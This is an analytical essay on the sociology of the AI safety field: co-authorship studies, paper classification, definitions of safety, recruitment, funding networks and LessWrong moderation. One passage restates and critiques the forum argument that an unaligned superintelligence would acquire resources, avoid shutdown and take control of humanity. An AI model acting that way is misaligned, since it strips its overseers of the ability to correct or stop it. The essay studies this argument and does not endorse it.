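The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figure for either field. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The same pattern appears in the example, where thirteen papers involve a safety researcher and nine of those (69%) stay within safety. Eleven involve an ethics researcher, and seven of those (64%) stay within ethics. Both percentages are below the overall 80% because the four cross-field papers count against each field separately, but only once in the overall total.

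The same arithmetic turns 73.5% and 68.2% into exactly 83.1% if every collaboration counted was between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers, or one of each. This condition is surprising because 51% of the authors in the network were labeled "mixed". If authors had paired up at random, about three quarters of the pairs would have included at least one mixed author. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated these pairs. If they excluded them, 83.1% is the share of collaborations among specialists only, and the measure leaves out the people most likely to work across the two fields.

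How much this matters depends on who the mixed authors are. Some probably work in both fields. But one keyword is enough to make an author mixed, and the safety list includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation", so others may be specialists who happened to use such a word. The safest reading is that dedicated safety researchers and dedicated ethics researchers rarely write together. The share of all collaborations that span the two fields is unknown.

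The paper also reports that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. According to its abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links. The results table instead gives a figure for authors: the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers.

Prolific authors lie on most of the short paths in almost any co-authorship network. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same people, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist without any split between the fields.

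The share of researcher pairs within five links of each other is better evidence of distance. It was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so part of the distance between the two groups arises because the ethics network is itself loosely connected.

### What safety papers study, and whom they mention

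Joint authorship reveals little about what the papers contain. To study the content, Mírian Silva, who did most of the work as a fellow at the organisation Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are on machine learning or language processing, and three are on ethics.

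A language model first put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, so that no relevant paper would be lost. This produced 8,374 candidates. A second model, given much longer instructions, removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded each paper's methods, its evidence, and any mention of race or of harm to people.

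The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout, and safety papers outnumbered them in 2025.

Some of that growth comes from the sorting rules. Research on tricking an image classifier with doctored pictures counted as reliability, but research on tricking a language model counted as safety. As researchers switched from image classifiers to language models, the same kind of work moved from reliability to safety. The rise is too steep for this to explain all of it, but "thirteen times as much safety research" still overstates how much people's concerns have changed.

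The two fields rely on quite different kinds of evidence. The table gives the share of papers that used each kind, and one paper can use several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics, such as benchmark scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
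| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers at these conferences almost never study people, and neither do nine in ten ethics papers. Two thirds of the ethics papers use automated metrics, and few are sociological studies based on interviews with people harmed by algorithms.

The papers' topics give a rough idea of the disciplines behind them. Among the safety papers, 72% were on the technical topics of interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended, while 1.3% were on policy and governance. Among the ethics papers, 4.3% were on governance and law and 7.4% on philosophical foundations.

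Theory's share of safety research has also fallen. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents and long a favourite subject on LessWrong, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those percentages work out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so output held roughly steady while the rest of the field grew. Silva and Oduro's statement that agent foundations almost disappeared is therefore true only of its share of papers.

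Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them merely as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities. Race was a substantial topic in 254 papers across both fields. More than half of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

Silva and Oduro interpret this through the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that modern Western thought takes one kind of person, the White, middle-class man, as the standard for humanity and treats everyone else as a deviation from it. Slavery and colonialism relied on that standard because they needed a category of people who counted as less than fully human. On this reading, the definition of AI safety sorts harms in a similar way. It classes harm that would reach the standard person as catastrophe and harm to Black people as bias, which is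 left to another field.

Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from this theory and stated beforehand which results would contradict them. They predicted that research on race would not appear where safety researchers publish, that safety research would rely on measurements of models instead of evidence from people, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem. All three predictions held. In one group of papers, for example, researchers found that toxic-language filters and training meant to make models behave well both worked badly for speakers of African American English. They presented these side effects of safety measures as questions of ethics.

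The predictions would also hold if safety researchers studied models and seldom thought about any people in particular. In safety, 11.3% of papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% in ethics. That explains part of why safety papers rarely mention race, but probably not all of it. About 13 ethics papers mentioned race for every hundred that mentioned harm to people, compared with about three in safety. The remaining gap could reflect whose harm the field takes seriously, as Wynter's theory suggests, or the way the study defined safety.

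### How the definition changes the result

Silva and Oduro limited the safety category to research on highly capable systems, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes it "partly true by construction" that research on race falls under ethics.

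They chose the narrow definition because leading AI companies use it in the policies that determine when a model is too dangerous to release. Most of those policies have no provision for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

To avoid relying on the definition, Silva and Oduro used three further measures: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where research on race appears. The last is the most convincing, since a conference programme does not depend on anyone's definition. The count of safety papers that mention race still relies on the definition, which determined which papers were classed as safety papers. The vocabulary measure is not entirely independent either, because the model that judged each author's vocabulary had already been told the paper's class.

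The study also covers only titles and abstracts, so it would count a safety paper as not addressing race if the paper mentioned its tests for racial bias only in the main text. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this limit and say their figures describe what researchers in each field choose to highlight.

Silva and Oduro's comparison with the earlier study shows the effect of the definition most clearly. They found 4,317 papers that both projects had examined and checked how their own first-stage classes matched Roytburg and Miller's labels. The table leaves out 344 papers on explainability.

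| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The columns on the right show Silva and Oduro's classes. The two projects largely agree on which papers are about ethics, but Silva and Oduro classified nearly three quarters of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as something else. Roytburg and Miller's "safety researchers" therefore include many people who make ordinary software more reliable and may never have read a post about superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% measures the separation between this large technical group and ethics researchers, which may differ from the separation between ethics researchers and people who worry about catastrophe.

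In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) used an even broader definition. They searched two large multidisciplinary databases, read the most promising results in full, and kept 383 papers. The most common risk in these papers was that a system would fail when its data were noisy or unusual. Of the eight categories, undesirable behaviour, which included existential risk, had the fewest papers. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety in fields like aviation and medicine, and that equating it with existential risk may drive away people who could contribute.

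The breadth they found comes partly from their search terms. Any paper on AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords could qualify, and "robust" is a standard term for systems that cope with noisy data. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro recorded. The results are good evidence that many researchers with no interest in extinction regard their work as safety, but weaker evidence of how common each concern is today.

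Counting papers cannot determine which definition of AI safety is right. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) judge definitions by how useful they would be. They favour the simplest one, which counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An audit of a hiring program for racial bias would qualify, and so would an argument that advanced AI would seek power. The definition would exclude some work, such as research on who has a legitimate right to control AI, because it does not aim to reduce harm.

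Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this broad definition with two narrower ones that they find in the field's own practice. The first limits safety to catastrophic risk from future systems, which excludes the hiring audit. They find this view in the AI Alignment Forum's description of itself, among other places. The second treats safety as a branch of engineering, which may include the hiring audit but excludes much of the philosophical work that started the field, along with proposals to license large AI models. They argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but then treat research on bias or privacy as marginal.

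The case for the broad definition is partly practical. A field's name affects who gets funding and who is invited to advise governments, so a definition that excludes useful work could lead to more harm. The effect depends on how funders and officials respond. A donor who cares only about extinction could accept the broad definition and keep funding the same projects.

Under the broad definition, nearly all of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers would count as safety. Race would then appear in about 7% of safety papers instead of 0.4%, without any change in what researchers wrote. The finding about race is therefore best understood as a finding about the companies' definition and the work it leaves out. Joint authorship depends less on labels, because giving two groups the same label would not change who writes papers together.

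### What conference papers leave out

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, testing for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons, although the field is known for its concern with these dangers. Silva and Oduro call this surprising in a community whose beliefs centre on catastrophe.

A likely explanation is that researchers publish this work elsewhere. The study left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Much of the argument about catastrophic risk appears in those places or on the forums, where authors can post within days and don't need benchmark results. Reviewers for machine learning conferences usually expect experiments, which researchers can't run on an actual global catastrophe.

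The other studies have similar gaps. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left LessWrong and the Alignment Forum out of their 2025 review, and wrote that a complete account of the field would need to analyse them. For their 2026 comparison, they added papers from company and laboratory websites but again excluded blog posts, which usually lack the standard information about authors and subjects that such an analysis needs.

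The figures for AI ethics have a similar problem. Legal scholars, philosophers and sociologists often publish in books or in their own fields' journals, which most of the studies leave out. A sample of papers from computing conferences will make any field look like computer science, so these figures probably underestimate how many disciplines AI ethics draws on.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a post on LessWrong, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. One reader objected that the list of papers reflected what people on LessWrong and a few prominent researchers regard as essential reading. The reader noted that about 5,000 papers cite just one of those listed, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A map based on those citing papers would cover a much larger and probably more varied group.

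All of these projects classify papers, so they offer only indirect evidence about what the authors studied. They count an interpretability paper as technical work even if a philosopher helped write it, and a fairness paper as ethics even if a physicist wrote it. The gap between training and subject may be especially wide on the forums, where nobody needs a credential to post. Among the writers who did most to shape LessWrong and the blogs around it, Hanson is an economist, Alexander is a psychiatrist, and Yudkowsky is self-taught.

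## Why do the participants resemble one another?

A small number of writers started the discussion of AI risk, and their readers went on to staff the field, fund it and recruit for it. Newcomers often found work through people who had read the same books. Recruiting through such connections can keep a group uniform for a long time even if nobody wants to exclude anyone. But this is only part of the explanation. Computer science had few women before LessWrong existed, and for years hardly anyone outside this circle wanted to do the work.

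### A few writers and their readers

According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, people might lose control of them. The people who built today's field began much later. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000. In 2003 Bostrom, at Oxford, published a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it kills them by turning everything within reach into paperclips.

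Effective altruism also began with Oxford philosophers. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities.

Shazeda Ahmed, who led the 2024 ethnography of the field, said recruits usually started with blogs, then moved on to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* or one of MacAskill's books (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink). Most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics.

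The reading list itself probably filtered who took part. It included Yudkowsky's writing, even his very long Harry Potter fan fiction. The people most likely to finish such reading know English well, have spare time, and enjoy following long arguments from abstract premises. They are more common in some professions and countries than in others.

### From reader to recruit

Student groups and career advisers turned some of these readers into researchers. The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that ranks the world's problems by how important they are, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how few people are working on them. AI safety scored especially well because few people were working on it. The organisation's job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

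Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science undergraduate who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum posts about how to make those models safer. This path starts with a campus group, and organisers put much of their effort into a few prestigious universities, so participants can end up alike even if nobody turns away people who are different.

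The makeup of groups varied from place to place. Agarwalla, an effective altruist, surveyed the movement's members about race in late 2019. One respondent described their student group as "a few girls and mostly boys who are all white and fairly well off". Another, who had run a local group in Britain for two years, said it was more ethnically diverse than the surrounding population.

### Money from a small circle

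American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations have depended on donors who were already worried about AI. Effective altruists supply only a small part of the world's money for global health or animal welfare, but Transformer reports that they dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early. The largest example is Coefficient Giving, which has spent $205 million on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which gave Transformer's journalists a reason to go easy on this circle, but they were quite critical of it.

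The same donors pay for much of the training. A close-knit group of funders with ties to effective altruism supports MATS and ARENA, two programmes that prepare people for alignment research. METR has hired former staff of 80,000 Hours and of two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

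Funders can make a field uniform even if they ignore applicants' sex and race. A researcher rejected by one funder can apply to another, but if both funders read the same forum and ask the same people for references, the second will probably reject them too. This hurts unfamiliar applicants most, because none of those people can vouch for them.

Funding also affects what newcomers learn. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the rush into mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a less critical explanation in a 2024 paper. They cited free pizza, students' need for advisers, and funders' need for people to give grants to.

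### Two cities and many friends

AI safety researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings, and some researchers live with, date and socialise online with one another almost exclusively. Transformer suggests that nearly all safety researchers in the Bay Area have close friends or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company.

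People elsewhere can read everything on the forums and still miss the conversations that lead to a job. One of Agarwalla's respondents, who lived in a relatively poor eastern European country, often felt excluded from the wider community's life and discussion, even though he would be counted in the White male majority in a survey.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, explained the appeal of hiring acquaintances. An unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" and takes work to assess, while someone Altair already knows is "just so much easier". Any small employer would recognise this appeal, but hiring this way makes each group of recruits partly resemble the last.

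Hiring through friends can slow changes in the make-up of an organisation's staff. Suppose an organisation has 20 staff, two of them women, and wants to hire 20 more people. Women are 30% of everyone qualified for the jobs. If it fills all 20 posts by open competition, it will hire about six women, and women will be eight of its 40 staff, or 20%. If it instead gives ten of the posts to friends of the staff, and the same share of the friends as of the staff are women, it will hire about one woman among the friends and three by open competition. Women will then be six of its 40 staff, or 15%.

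Hiring friends slows the change in this example, but it doesn't explain why the organisation started with only two women. Explaining that requires looking at who founded it and who was available.

### The epistemic community: Ahmed and colleagues

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang make the fullest attempt to describe how these habits work together. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture consists of the everyday practices members use to turn their moral convictions into claims that they and others treat as knowledge.

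The project began in 2022 with a list of grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund was giving large sums to AI safety and related causes, and the researchers looked at who received the grants and where those people had come from. (The exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved.) They then studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, there is also a companion project on what alignment researchers do at work.

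Ahmed and colleagues analyse four sites. The first is online community-building, meaning the forums and career advice, where newcomers find people who take their worries seriously. Ahmed told Overthink that this seemed to be among what members wanted most, and that some people wore effective altruist merchandise while explaining that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

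Members also forecast when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. The community has set up its own polling organisations, which measure how many people expect AI to kill everyone, and it passes the results to journalists and officials.

The third site is safety research, much of which researchers post on the forums without peer review. Because they regard the problem as urgent, they build on one another's posts very quickly. The fourth is prize competitions, in which a sponsor offers money for the best work on a question. These can bring in outsiders, but the sponsor chooses the question and usually the judges.

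The paper's main claim is that building the community and producing the knowledge sustain each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is ten years away gives a career adviser a good reason to tell a student to change plans. The student learns the field's vocabulary on a forum, enters a competition and gets noticed. The student then receives a grant, and their research becomes evidence for the next forecast. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the ideas with them. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimated that about a fifth of the people on recent TIME lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety.

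Ahmed is a critic of the field, and the paper appeared in a special issue alongside many other critics. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. Ahmed is milder about the members themselves, describing most of those interviewed as "very earnest" and noting that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists.

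A more serious difficulty is the lack of a comparison with another field. Economists also have a canon, prizes, forecasts, a job market and colleagues in government, and each of these supports the others. Ahmed partly concedes this. When people ask whether the community has distorted institutions such as think tanks and philanthropies, Ahmed answers that the community is using them as they were designed to be used. AI safety may still be unusually closed, since the same few people can write, review and fund a piece of work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights the study's observation that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation. But showing that AI safety is more closed than other young fields would take a second ethnography, of one of those fields.

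The account explains very well how people come to share a vocabulary and a sense of urgency. But forecasts and prizes are not obviously more attractive to men, so the shortage of women needs a further explanation.

### Staying out of the universities

Academic publishing could have brought these researchers into contact with people outside their group, since journal editors send papers to reviewers the author didn't choose, but many in AI safety avoid it. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia usually gave one of three reasons when asked why. Some said, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

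Only the first of these reasons is an argument for staying apart. Outsiders will find it the most worrying, because a researcher can't know in advance who would have had something useful to say. Language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods.

There are better arguments for staying out of academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the leading edge of AI. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel that writing papers wastes the time left. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. So many overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT that one major conference publicly condemned the practice.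 People who trust each other can also share unfinished or sensitive results that they would not send to strangers.

The need for speed is a good reason to publish online without waiting for reviewers, as most machine learning researchers now do. It is a weaker reason to hire friends, because a bad hire also wastes time and an open search may find someone better. Trust is a stronger argument for close networks, at least for research that could help someone do harm.

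The community's best defence against the charge of insularity may be that academics helped to cause it, by leaving the community to work on the problem almost alone for close to a decade. Saphra told Transformer that academics were wary of the field, as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them. There were exceptions, such as Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But a young researcher who wanted to work on alignment in 2012 could expect few academic jobs and some ridicule. Those who went ahead anyway were presumably people who were in a position to take the risk, or whose friends admired them for taking it.

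### Would the field look much the same anyway?

Some of the resemblance comes from computer science. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts women at 22% of the AI workforce, 28 percentage points short of an even split. Among LessWrong's 2024 survey respondents, the share was about 12%, ten points lower. If the forums had drawn people at random from the AI workforce, their gap from an even split would still have been nearly three quarters as large. This is a rough estimate, since many forum users have never worked in AI.

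People who study AI risk professionally are also fairly similar to the forums' members. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on an international panel of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 269 who gave a gender, 68.4% were men and 26.4% were women. Of the 211 whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe, and five people were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. The panel was still about as male as effective altruism, and nearly as Western. However, the organisers may have found some of these experts through the same networks, which would make the panel weaker evidence that the resemblance extends beyond them.

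Interest is harder to measure. The earlier figures showed that MATS applicants' preferred research areas differed by gender, so some sorting by interest does occur. But people's interests depend partly on what they hear about and whom they meet. Surveying only people who already take part can't show whether other students decided against the subject or never came across it.

Unwelcoming treatment is the remaining explanation, but there is little direct evidence about it. Agarwalla's survey had 94 participants, 27 of whom identified as non-white. Among the 16 non-white or mixed-race people who described their experiences, most reported nothing bad, and one described almost every effective altruist they had met as warm or at least "neutrally nice". Three described bad experiences of their own. One, a woman of colour, said a manager had treated her criticisms of the organisation as oversensitivity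 and told her off for wearing leggings. Another had heard a colleague or acquaintance say that brown women were less competent.

All three worked, or had worked, at effective altruist organisations. Agarwalla suggests that such people spend more time in the community and so have more chances of a bad experience. The survey had no question about where people worked, so its results cannot show how many other employees had no complaints.

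One respondent, who was often a very visible minority in a group, hesitated to disagree on smaller matters for fear of looking like the one who "doesn't get it". This respondent spoke up less even though others had always listened respectfully. Such hesitation may affect the quality of the discussion more than insults, which are rarer, and it would not show up in a count of complaints.

Agarwalla advertised the survey on the EA Forum and in effective altruist Facebook groups, so it was unlikely to reach people who had left or who had come to one meeting and not returned. Those people would know most about exclusion, so three bad reports out of 16 could understate the problem. They could also overstate it, since people who care about ethnic diversity were more likely to answer.

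Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed 1,260 professionals in the wider AI field between November 2023 and March 2024, of whom 796 finished the questionnaire. Members of under-represented groups and disabled people reported worse experiences at work than their colleagues did. The researchers recruited largely through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, which may have attracted people with more bad experiences to report. Poor treatment probably helps keep women out of AI, and so out of AI safety. But it would explain why LessWrong has a smaller share of women than AI does only if women were treated worse on LessWrong, and neither survey tested that.

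People can also feel like outsiders because of the questions they ask. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers describe feeling alienated in computational AI research and then at home among critical scholars of technology at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. They ran a reading group there on a paper about eugenic ideas behind modern AI. Three people's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests how a community may lose people who think differently even if no one is rude to them.

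### What growth has changed since 2023

Isolation was once an excuse for the field being so close-knit, but that isolation has largely ended. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, alignment became what Saphra calls a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and women were 31% of those who gave a gender in its latest round. The governments of Britain, Canada and Australia have started funding safety research. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who works with whom and finds that researchers with credentials in both academia and industry connect the two.

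There are also more sources of money than before, but they are still fairly similar. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and the investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the main funders, and suspects that both investors' fortunes also depend heavily on AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. That projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public when Stan (2026) reported it in September in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

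Many effective altruists work at these companies, so some of the new donors will know the old grantees personally. Others may not, and with more donors, an applicant rejected by one has a better chance of getting money from another. Coefficient Giving is also looking beyond the people it knows. In September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found new AI safety organisations, although it still decides who gets the money.

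Politics may also be narrowing the range of people who take part. In September 2026 several officials in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, and one at the Pentagon called its ideology "dangerous". In most surveys of these communities, there were already fewer conservatives than women. The attacks give young Republicans who worry about AI another reason to avoid these communities, or at least the effective altruist label.

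## How do language and forum rules affect which arguments are taken seriously?

Anyone with an account can argue about AI risk on LessWrong or the EA Forum, but moderators read a new member's first contribution before publishing it, and readers expect the writer to know the ideas that are popular on the site. Votes determine how many people see a post, and votes from long-standing members count for more. These rules keep out many poor contributions. They can also keep out a good argument written in an unfamiliar style, though the evidence on how often that happens is much weaker than the evidence on how the rules work.

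### What a newcomer should already know

LessWrong's moderators compare the site to a mathematics conference, where speakers assume that everyone knows calculus. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* names some of the ideas that users are assumed to know, including "Conservation of Expected Evidence", the rule that someone who is sure the next piece of evidence will strengthen a belief should strengthen it now.

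LessWrong recommends that newcomers read Yudkowsky's Sequences and his Harry Potter novel, along with a collection of Scott Alexander's essays, but doesn't require it. Moderators judge a first contribution partly on whether the writer reasons in probabilities and answers the arguments that members have already made. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard because so many want to write about it. Newcomers may argue against a common LessWrong position if they address the existing arguments for it.

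Much of the required knowledge exists elsewhere under other names. Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that 60% of the Sequences was standard positions, 25% was ideas that a determined reader could find in other places, and 15% was original. If that is roughly right, a philosopher or a psychologist may know most of the content and still look ignorant of it. One effective altruist recalled an experienced member explaining a very common economic concept as a "concept from EA" to a newcomer who had studied economics and found this off-putting. Another recalled a colleague who thought that "carving reality at its joints" was a LessWrong phrase, though philosophers usually credit it to Plato. These are anecdotes, but Yudkowsky's estimate suggests that such mix-ups should be common.

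The guide also advises newcomers to avoid arguing over definitions. That advice is sensible when two people are stuck on the meaning of a word, but less helpful to a critic from AI ethics, whose main objection may be that the forums' definition of "safety" leaves out discrimination.

### One forum argument in ordinary words

A regular might compress the basic case for worrying about AI into three sentences. By orthogonality, an ASI could have any terminal goal. By instrumental convergence, nearly any such goal gives it reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. An unaligned ASI therefore disempowers humanity by default. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and a terminal goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.)

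In ordinary words, an AI could be far cleverer than any person and still have goals that people find pointless or dreadful, because being good at achieving goals doesn't make the goals good. Whatever its goals, it would have a better chance of achieving them if it had more money, machines and electricity, and if nobody could switch it off. So if people build such an AI before they know how to make it share their goals, it will probably take control away from them, even if it bears them no ill will.

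The plain version is nearly three times as long and still leaves out most of the reasoning. One LessWrong user counted 2,246 words in the article on orthogonality and 3,225 in the one on instrumental convergence, both standard explanations on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create. Two people who have read both articles can skip the explanations and go straight to their disagreement.

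The short version also makes the argument look more conclusive than it is. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, but the conclusion is about what will happen, and orthogonality leaves open which goals an AI will get from the training that companies actually use. The words "by default" hide that gap, as well as an estimate of how hard people will try to prevent the outcome. Having a reason to acquire resources also doesn't mean an AI would be able to seize them. The plain version says "probably", which prompts readers to ask how probable the outcome is, and why.

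### Moderators and rate limits

When LessWrong's team began reviewing every newcomer's comments, one moderator reported that the team was rejecting about nine a day, while two or three a day from newish users met the standard. A note to new users compared a first post to a university application. One user objected that the people who took this warning most seriously would wait too long to post. The moderator shared the worry, because careful people may write better posts. Another user compared the situation to an orchestra audition, saying that nobody blames the orchestra when a musician is too nervous to try out.

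LessWrong can exclude people who make a sincere effort. In *What's with all the bans recently?*, a user unhappy about the bans said that almost everyone affected was trying to reason well. A moderator replied that genuine effort does not make LessWrong a good place for someone. A rejected newcomer, writing in *Issue with AI alignment*, argued that diversity is a competitive advantage and wondered how many others the moderators had turned away the same way. LessWrong publishes the posts it rejects, so outside readers could judge how many deserved better.

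After the first review, software limits how often some users can write. Under the rules dated January 2025 in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, users with less than 5 karma may write up to three comments a day and two posts a week. Users whose karma falls to −1 or below may write one comment a day and one post every two weeks, and heavier downvoting brings stricter limits. The strictest limits apply only if several people have downvoted the user, so that one reader cannot impose them alone.

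This safeguard works poorly. The moderator who designed it admitted that people who comment a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their comments. One more strong downvote can then trigger a limit. The software counts only the 20 most recent contributions, so one user who had been limited advised others to push out their unpopular comments by posting dull ones that nobody would vote on. Another user had waited seven days to complain. An administrator replied that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad", but thought that the limits affected very few people.

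The EA Forum has similar rules. Its moderators check each new user's first post or comment, which the forum describes as a measure against spam. In August 2025 it adopted LessWrong's automatic limits, partly because more new users were posting low-quality text written by AI.

In 2025 LessWrong barred first-time writers from submitting any AI output but let established users use it with care. When it changed the policy in 2026, LessWrong admitted that moderators had enforced the earlier rules fairly consistently against new users but "very inconsistently" against existing ones. The software now automatically rejects posts by either group if they score too high on an AI detector, unless the author has put the AI's text in a labelled block. The moderators' reason is that readers want to know what a person believes, and that a sentence generated by a language model is not evidence of that.

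Several established users objected. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, dictates drafts and has a language model tidy them. He feared he would have to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had given them a score of zero. A newcomer who writes in English as a second language may depend on such help more than Nanda does, and has no popular posts to point to. It is unknown whether the detector rejects such newcomers more often.

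### How weighted votes change a score

On LessWrong, a reader can click once for a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong one. The weight of each depends on the voter's karma, according to a table by the site's developer jimrandomh and others. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a new user, 2 from someone with 10 karma, 6 with 1,000, 9 with 10,000, and 16 with 500,000.

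Suppose a newcomer's first comment gets nine upvotes from fairly new users with 20 karma each and three downvotes from veterans with 10,000 karma each.

| How people vote | Nine newer users | Three veterans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts as one | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Everyone votes normally | +9 | −6 | +3 |
| Only the veterans vote strongly | +9 | −27 | −18 |
| Everyone votes strongly | +18 | −27 | −9 |

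In the last two rows, the comment's score is negative even though three quarters of the voters liked it. This also makes the newcomer's total karma negative, which limits them to one comment a day. By the same arithmetic, a good comment that three veterans liked would have a positive score even if nine newer users disliked it.

Most of the effect comes from strong votes. With normal votes, the veterans' votes count only twice as much as the others', and the comment ends up with a respectable score. So the outcome depends a lot on how readily veterans use strong votes against a view they think is wrong. The sites' published rules don't show how often they do this.

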